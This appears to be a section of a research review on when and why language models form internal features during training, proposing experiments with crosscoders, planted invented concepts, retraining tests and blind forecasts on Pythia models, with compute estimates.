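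*Mechanistic Data Attribution* combines a formula for finding influential samples with retraining tests. The formula is derived from the best weights for a whole data set, so it ignores the order of the samples, while the retraining tests keep the order of one run fixed. This difference may matter little for induction heads, since influential samples had about the same effect wherever the researchers put them within the period studied. It probably matters more for verbatim memorisation. Biderman and colleagues report that an early test in Pythia found no effect of order, but later studies with better methods found that models are more likely to memorise text that appears late in training.

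### Where the causes are known

Induction heads have the best-understood origins. In small models, researchers can make them form earlier by changing the architecture or adding repetitive text, and later by removing such text. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied a still simpler setting, with a minimal task and a modified transformer, and proved that training stays within 19 dimensions of the space of possible weights. In their experiments, only three of these dimensions accounted for the head's emergence. Within those three, the time until the head emerges grows with the square of the context length.

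Nobody has yet combined these results into one explanation for an ordinary language model. The theory gives the time at which the mechanism forms in a simplified network, and the retraining experiments show which text speeds up its formation in a real one, but neither predicts the step at which a given Pythia model will form its induction heads. The retraining experiments also only cover models of up to 160 million parameters.

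The evidence on syntactic attention is more about the mechanism's effects than its causes. For knowledge of a narrow subject, researchers know which documents are responsible but have not traced the mechanism. Zucchet and colleagues' experiment with invented biographies comes closer to explaining recall fully, though why the attention patterns take so long to form is still partly a guess. Transplanting heads repaired Pythia's mistakes with names, but this shows only what those heads do at a given checkpoint.

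The causes of latents are the least explored. Studies that ablate crosscoder latents test what the latents do rather than what caused them to form. The closest thing to a test of formation is He and colleagues' experiment with the readout's learning rate. It establishes a cause of when the latents form, but not why the model formed those latents rather than others.

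## Experiments that would close the gap

No published study has followed a piece of knowledge from the training text, through a latent, to the model's answers. Six experiments would test the steps along that path one at a time. Researchers have done parts of most of them, and the rest are new proposals.

The compute estimates below are rough. They are based on the assumptions that training a language model takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token and that an A100 GPU performs about 10¹⁴ operations per second in practice. For crosscoders, I assume 4 A100-hours of training per checkpoint, the rate for the three-checkpoint crosscoders of Bayazit and colleagues. Training a 160-million-parameter model for 10,000 steps, or 21 billion tokens, would then take about 56 A100-hours.

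| Experiment | Question | What exists already | A100-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null baselines | How many latents seem to emerge when nothing is learned? | Baselines for finished models and for the readout | 2,200 |
| Planted knowledge | Can a crosscoder find and date a concept that arrived at a known time? | The planting, but not the latents | 3,800 |
| Replication | Does a latent's date depend on the model or on the dictionary? | Separate studies of each kind of seed | 2,900 |
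| Coverage | How much of the fall in loss do the latents account for? | Most of the measurements, for a few models | A few, given a crosscoder |
| Latent to data and back | Which text does a latent depend on? | Retraining tests for attention heads | 1,000 |
| Forecasts | Can latents predict what a run will learn, and when? | Blind tests for induction heads in tiny models | 1,100 |

### Null baselines for emerging latents

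A crosscoder fitted to a training run will generally find some latents whose decoder norms rise over time. Researchers need to know how many such latents would appear in a network that learns nothing before they can judge how many reflect learning. Stecher and colleagues report that about 35% of the long-lived latents in Pythia-160M were already weakly active at step 0, but without that baseline it is hard to say whether this is a lot.

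Thirty-two copies of one random network would be too easy a baseline, because nothing changes from one copy to the next. Researchers could instead start from the step-0 weights and add random noise from one checkpoint to the next, scaled so that each weight matrix moves as far as it did in the real run. They could also shuffle the entries of each weight matrix in the real checkpoints, using the same shuffle at every checkpoint. The weights would then grow as they did in training, but the network would no longer compute anything useful. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), a study of how models plan rhymes, uses three random and three weight-shuffled networks as controls, but only for one point in training. The effect it investigates did not appear in any of them.

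Another baseline is a model trained on text with the words in random order. Such a model can learn word frequencies and topics but not grammar, so a latent that emerges in it on the usual schedule is not evidence that a model has learned grammar. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), which compares models' representations with brain recordings, includes models trained on shuffled text. No published study seems to have fitted a crosscoder to such a training run.

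The experiment would count emergent latents and record when each one emerges, using the same threshold for real runs and baselines. If a real run had 10,000 emergent latents and a noise baseline had 1,000, about 10% of the real run's latents would probably be artefacts. A noise baseline that produced nearly as many emergent latents as the real run, or the same burst around step 1,000, would count against the method.

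The result could go either way. Heap and colleagues got good explanation scores from random networks, but *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports the opposite for a method that looks for readable features in a model's raw dimensions. None of the 175 features tested reached the threshold in untrained versions of two models, though 11 did in a third.

Three baseline networks are too few. In *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, every model trained on children's stories scored above every random network on two benchmarks, yet the differences did not survive correction for multiple tests, largely because there were only three random networks. If all n real runs score above all m baseline runs, the two-sided p-value of a rank test is

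p = 2 · n! · m! / (n + m)!,

which is 0.1 for three against three and 0.008 for five against five. The estimate in the table covers crosscoders for five real runs, five noise baselines and five runs on shuffled text.

### Planting knowledge at known times

The best way to test a method for dating when a model learned a concept is to try it on a concept whose date is already known. Researchers can create such concepts by inventing them and adding them to the training text only from a chosen step onwards, since the model can't have learned them any earlier.

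Several groups have planted known texts in training data. For *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) added book passages, biographies and test questions to the training text of models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. They randomly chose how many times each text appeared, from 0 to 256, and trained matching models without the additions. They also trained six models with the texts added during only one half or one quarter of training. Models given the texts only in the first quarter no longer had them memorised at the end, while models given them only in the last quarter memorised more than models given them throughout training.

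The Hubble checkpoints are public, so researchers could fit crosscoders to them now. The models trained on early insertions are especially useful because they are known to forget the inserted text, so a crosscoder ought to show something fading. But a text that appears 256 times in 100 billion tokens would appear only about once in a 400-million-token sample of the same mixture. Researchers fitting a crosscoder to a sample of that size would have to add extra copies of the text.

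Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, planted facts about invented entities in the training text of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Every 1,000 steps, they measured the probability the model assigned to these facts and adjusted how often the facts appeared, to keep learning on a planned schedule. The final probability was 0.05, below the target of 0.08, and the model answered 25% of the related questions correctly. They ran nine other experiments in the same training run and found negligible interference between the experiments. A study of latents could likewise share a training run, and its cost, with other experiments.

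The amount of planted text may change the timing of some stages of learning but not others. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* describes small models trained on ordinary text mixed with different amounts of a comparison task. Their early reliance on the entities' frequency peaked at step 200 and faded by step 1,000 regardless of the amount, but the amount determined whether the models ever learned the correct method.

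*LECAT* (2026) comes closest to the experiment needed here. Its models were trained on simple stories mixed with text about two invented groups, one of which, the "valins", is poor. The study scored memorisation, generalisation and sensitivity to context at checkpoints 100 steps apart. Like the other studies, it measured what the models said and did not look for latents.

### A worked example with 60 invented concepts

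Researchers could train five models the size of Pythia-160M, with different seeds, for 10,000 steps each. They would invent 60 concepts and give each two names. For example, "velk" and "tormid" might both mean a river boat made of reeds. The second name matters because an SAE can find a latent for a rare string of letters even in a random network. A latent for the concept should activate on both names.

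The invented names must not appear in the pre-training data. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) reports a search for invented names in the Pile. The median invented name appeared 0 to 2 times, depending on the category, compared with 112 to 1,989 times for real names. Some invented names occur by accident, so researchers should search for each one and discard any that turn up.

For each seed, they would randomly assign ten concepts to each combination of three frequencies and two starting steps. Another 20 concepts would never appear in training. A language model could write the passages, each about 40 tokens long and using one of the two names. The table shows the plan and when the model would learn each concept if it needed 1,000 mentions, an arbitrary figure.

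| Mentions per step | Total from step 2,000 | Total from step 6,000 | Mentions in 400 million tokens | Learned at step, if planted from 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80,000 | 40,000 | 1,900 | 2,100 |
| 1 | 8,000 | 4,000 | 190 | 3,000 |
| 0.1 | 800 | 400 | 19 | not by the end |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | never |

This adds up to about 1.3 million passages and 53 million tokens, or 0.25% of the training text. Each model would have a control model trained with the same seed and data order, but with ordinary text in place of the planted passages.

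The researchers would save a checkpoint every 100 steps and fit each crosscoder to 32 of them, one every 500 steps plus 11 more soon after the two starting points. For each planted model, they would fit crosscoders to two bodies of text, one with the concepts at their training frequencies and one enriched to contain each concept about 2,000 times. Comparing the results would separate concepts the model never learned from those the crosscoder had too few examples to find. With two dictionary seeds for each body of text and one crosscoder for each twin, they would fit 25 crosscoders in total.

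To measure recovery, they would choose the latent that best matches each concept on half of the test passages and score it on the other half. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses the F1 score for comparing latents with known features. It combines precision, the share of a latent's activity that is correct, with recall, the share of the concept's appearances that it catches:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall).

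A latent that is active on 90 of 100 passages about velks and on 30 other passages has a precision of 0.75, a recall of 0.90 and an F1 of 0.82. It would count as a match if the F1 threshold were 0.8.

The researchers would date each latent to the first checkpoint at which its decoder norm passes half its maximum, since only the shape of the norm's curve is meaningful. For comparison, they would train a linear probe for the concept on each checkpoint's activations and record when probe accuracy gets halfway from chance to its final value. They would also test when the model can answer questions about the concept.

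| Result | Meaning |
|---|---|
| One latent matches both names, and its date is within 500 steps of the probe's | The crosscoder can find and date knowledge of this frequency |
| The latent appears only with enriched text | The crosscoder had too few examples, so missing latents for rare facts are weak evidence about a model |
| The model answers correctly and the probe works, but no latent matches even with enriched text | The crosscoder misses something the model has learned |
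| Each name has its own latent, but no latent matches both | The crosscoder tracks words, not the concept |
| The latent's norm is high before the concept first appears | The crosscoder carries information back from later checkpoints, or the latent began as one for spelling |
| The latent's date is more than 500 steps after the probe's | The sparsity penalty may be hiding weak features |
| Concepts absent from training get equally good latents | The search finds matches by chance |
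| Switching off a matching latent does not affect the answers | The model does not rely on that latent |
| The model never learns the concept | The crosscoder has not been tested, and the concept needs more mentions |

The researchers should decide beforehand what counts as failure. A reasonable rule would cover the most frequent concepts, with enriched text, and count only those that the model's answers and the probe both show it has learned. The crosscoder would fail if it recovered fewer than half of these concepts or if its typical dating error exceeded 500 steps. There would be up to 100 cases (20 concepts in each of five models). With all 100, a recovery rate of 80% would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, and somewhat more in practice because concepts in the same model share a crosscoder.

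We could also use the frequencies to test two theories. If the quantisation model is right, a concept mentioned ten times as often should be learned about ten times as fast, counting from its first mention. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, as dictionaries grow they recover the most common features first and then progressively rarer ones. On text with the training frequencies, a larger crosscoder should therefore add rare concepts without losing common ones.

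This experiment would take about 3,800 A100-hours, which is a lot of compute for a university group but little by the standards of the field. *How to inject knowledge efficiently?* (2025), which varied the frequency of planted facts across many model sizes, reports using over 2,000 hours on a cluster of 128 A100s, or about 256,000 A100-hours.

### A cheaper rehearsal with synthetic activations

Before training any language models, researchers could check that crosscoders work on artificial activations. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a suitable starting point. It has 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions, which vary realistically in how often they are active. Many features form hierarchies in which, for example, "dog" can be active only if "animal" is. Training one SAE on it takes 15 to 20 minutes on an H100 GPU.

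None of the five types of SAE tested recovered the features perfectly. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose their active latents one after another, reconstructed the activations well by exploiting overlaps between features, without learning the features themselves. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed the activations poorly but matched the true features best.

Researchers could add a time dimension to the benchmark by creating 32 artificial checkpoints, giving each feature a known starting time and growth curve, and rotating all the directions at one point to imitate the turn around step 1,000. At 20 minutes per checkpoint, training a crosscoder would take about 11 H100-hours. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that a method that fails when features are sparse and linear by construction is unlikely to work in a real model. By the same reasoning, if a crosscoder gets the starting times wrong here, we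 should have little trust in its dates for Pythia.

### Assigning the variation to its sources

Biderman and colleagues point out that averaging over seeds treats differences between runs as noise. This makes sense for explaining a training recipe, but not for explaining one particular model. For latents, researchers first need to know how large the differences are and whether they come from the model.

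Some abilities vary a great deal between training runs. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, tested five small Pythia sizes, with ten seeds of each, on simple tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence. Among the smallest models, some seeds never learned to continue the sequence, and others learned it at very different points in training. All ten seeds at both 160 million and 410 million parameters learned it, and larger models tended to learn sooner.

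In each case, the probability of the right answer jumped between two checkpoints. Baherwani and colleagues copied the attention patterns of 16 heads from the checkpoint just after the jump into the one just before it, which recovered most of the improvement. Each main test used a single prompt and counted an answer as learned when it became the model's top prediction, which makes learning look more sudden than it is. Even so, the variation between seeds is a reason not to date an ability from one run.

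For latents, the experiment would use five PolyPythia runs with 160 million parameters, three dictionary seeds per run, and two sets of checkpoints, one with half as many as the other. That makes 30 crosscoders and needs no new language models. Latents in different runs have no common numbering, so the researchers would compare groups selected by a fixed rule, such as all latents that are active on plural subjects. They could then model a group's median date, on a scale of doublings, as

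date = overall mean + training seed + dictionary seed within that run + checkpoint spacing + remaining error.

Suppose the variance is 0.04 between training seeds and 0.12 between dictionary seeds, with the other terms negligible. With n runs and m dictionaries per run, the variance of the average date is

0.04/n + 0.12/(n · m).

Fitting ten crosscoder dictionaries to one run would give 0.052, while fitting one to each of five runs would give 0.032, because adding dictionaries to a single run can't remove the variation between runs.

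It would count against the method if dictionary seeds caused more variation than training seeds, because a latent's date would then depend more on the crosscoder than on the model. It would also count against the method if halving the number of checkpoints moved dates by more than the resulting increase in the gap between checkpoints. Dictionary size could also cause variation, since He and colleagues found that the shares of readout latents that decay early or emerge late varied with the dictionary's width and sparsity.

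### Coverage of the fall in loss

A history of latents might be accurate but leave out most of what the model learns. To measure this, let L be the model's loss at a checkpoint and L̂ its loss when reconstructions replace the activations of one layer. The coverage of a stage of training from checkpoint s to checkpoint t is

coverage = (L̂ₛ − L̂ₜ) / (Lₛ − Lₜ).

Calculating coverage requires the loss increases that Bayazit and colleagues measured in Pythia-1B (0.03, 0.16 and 0.54 at their three checkpoints) and the drop in the model's own loss between checkpoints. If that loss fell by 1.30 between the first two checkpoints and by 0.95 between the last two (both invented numbers), coverage would be 90% for the first interval and 60% for the second. No one seems to have reported coverage for each stage of training, though it takes only a few A100-hours once a crosscoder exists.

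High coverage can be misleading, because a very simple reconstruction might do just as well. One control would replace each activation with the average for that token across contexts at that checkpoint. If this covered nearly as much of the fall in loss, the latents would explain little beyond the identity of the current token. Another control would be a crosscoder with frozen random decoder directions, like the controls Korznikov and colleagues used for SAEs.

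Second, the improvement may come from later in the network. He et al. took Pythia-1B's final activations at step 256 and applied the readout from step 1,000, which lowered the loss by 1.50 without changing the activations. Researchers who test coverage by reconstructing a middle layer would count such an improvement as covered, even though the layer's latents didn't cause it. They should therefore also remove only the latents that emerged during the stage and measure how much of the fall in loss disappears.

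If coverage stayed below half in late training, or barely beat the average activation for each token, the latents could not serve as a general account of what the model learned, though they might still be useful for particular skills. Even high coverage would need support from the planting experiment, because an SAE can reconstruct activations well without finding the true features.

### From a latent to its data and back

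Chen, Luo and Pan predicted which text builds an attention head and tested the prediction by retraining. Their work on SAE latents stopped at the prediction. To complete the test, researchers could take 20 latents that emerge in Pythia-160M after step 1,000 and continue training from a checkpoint just before each one appears. For each latent, they would compare four continuations:

- one without the text that influence scores rank highest for that latent;
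- one without the text on which the latent is most active;
- one without random text, matched for source, length and word frequency;
- one with nothing removed, which all the latents that share a starting checkpoint can use.

Removing the text that activates a latent is an important control, because this text is much easier to find than influential text and removing it may weaken the latent just as much. If removing influential text reduced a latent's strength by 40%, activating text by 38% and matched random text by 5%, researchers would have found data that matter, but influence scores would have been barely better than activations for finding them.

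A single crosscoder fitted to all four continuations would give each latent one decoder norm per continuation, whereas separate dictionaries would be hard to compare. The crosscoder should use BatchTopK to avoid the artefacts of an L1 penalty. The researchers should also measure the other 19 latents. If these weaken as much as the target does, the deleted text was probably just good training text in general. Finally, the researchers would put the deleted text back and see whether the target latent recovers.

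The influence scores would fail the test if removing the top-ranked text had no more effect than removing matched random text. A small effect would be harder to interpret. Chen, Luo and Pan found that the top 10% of samples accounted for up to half of the total influence on a head, so deleting them leaves at least half in place, which may be why the heads formed anyway. Latents for narrow subjects, which depend on few documents, are therefore better candidates for this test than latents for grammar.

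With 2,000 steps per continuation, the retraining would take about 700 A100-hours and the crosscoders about 300, not counting the influence scores or repeats with other seeds.

### Forecasts fixed in advance

Explaining a training run afterwards is easier than predicting it. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) is the most rigorous attempt at prediction so far. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, changing only the seed, and tried to forecast when each would learn to copy from earlier repetitions. Howe based the forecasts on the formation of a head that attends to the previous token, a component that induction heads need.

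The models learned to copy between steps 5,650 and 7,400, typically 975 steps after the signal. The order in which they showed the signal closely matched the order in which they learned to copy, with a rank correlation of 0.977. A rule based on the training loss had the same correlation but gave only 50 steps of warning, because it mostly detected the change as it was happening. Forecasts should therefore be scored on lead time as well as accuracy.

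Howe then tested the rule on new runs without changing it. The predicted 300-step window contained the true date in 10 of 10 runs with a wider model and sparser repetition, and in 9 of 10 with a different artificial language. The rule gave no false alarms in networks that could not learn to copy, either because their text had no repetition or they had only one layer.

To find the rule's weakness, Howe designed a language in which attending to the previous token is useful even without repetition. The rule then gave a false alarm in all 10 networks that could not learn induction. When the rule also required early signs of copying, it gave no false alarms and 1,900 steps of warning.

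The fixed interval of 975 steps also depended on the training settings, and halving the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled it. Howe replaced it with a ratio, predicting that the ability would appear at about 1.19 times the step at which the signal appears. This rule passed a blind test on five runs with a new learning rate, but its prediction window is wide, from 1.11 to 1.36 times the signal's step. The latest step in the window is 23% later than the earliest, while the steps at which the ability appeared in the original 30 runs differed by at most 31%.

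This is much stronger evidence than matching signals to events afterward, and Howe also reports the predictions that failed. But the networks were tiny, their language was artificial, and researchers already knew which mechanism to look for. In ordinary pre-training, the hard part is predicting something whose mechanism nobody has described.

A forecast for latents would specify which groups will emerge, in what order and when. It would be published before training starts or at an agreed early step. It should be compared with at least three baselines: the loss curve, dates predicted from word and n-gram frequencies, and dates copied from an earlier run with a different seed. The copied dates may be hard to beat, because different models learn skills in similar orders. Liu and colleagues suggest using this shared order to check whether a run is on schedule.

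Errors are best measured in doublings, so that predicting step 4,000 for something that happens at step 8,000 is an error of 1. The improvement over a baseline is then

skill = 1 − (forecast's average error / baseline's average error).

If predictions copied from an earlier run were off by 0.4 doublings on average and the latent-based forecast by 0.3, the forecast's skill would be 25%. A skill near zero would mean that latents add almost nothing to prediction, however readable they are. Twenty new runs of a 160-million-parameter model would take about 1,100 A100-hours, not counting monitoring.

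Stecher and colleagues' method for predicting which latents will last is ready for a blind test. They fitted and cross-validated it on the same runs. Someone could freeze the method, apply it to step 1,000 of the nine additional PolyPythia runs of the same size, and only then look at the later checkpoints.

### Open models and developers' own runs

Pythia and PolyPythias are enough for the replication and coverage experiments and for most of the null baselines. The planting and data-removal experiments require new training runs, but these can use public text and be small enough for outside researchers to afford.

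Public checkpoints also allow some blind forecasts, but they can be too far apart to test precise forecasts of when an ability appears. In all five Pythia models that Howe examined, copying first appeared in the checkpoint at about 2.1 billion tokens. The previous checkpoint is at 1.07 billion, so the models could have started copying at token counts that differ by almost a factor of two. Olmo 3 7B has a similar gap, but its code and data are public, so researchers could fill it by rerunning the first 1,000 steps with frequent checkpoints. This would take about 470 A100-hours.

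Experiments on the most capable models require their developers' participation. Outsiders do not have these models' early checkpoints, so they cannot track latents or measure coverage, and without the training text they cannot trace a latent to its data. Only a developer can register a forecast before one of these models' training runs starts. Developers could run the experiments internally and publish the scores without releasing weights or data.

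A developer could also plant a few dozen harmless concepts in a production run. The 53 million tokens in the worked example would be less than a hundred-thousandth of a 15-trillion-token run, but they would probably not be enough. Wei and colleagues found that, with the same number of copies, models memorised text less well when training on 500 billion tokens than on 100 billion, so the number of mentions would have to grow with the length of the run.
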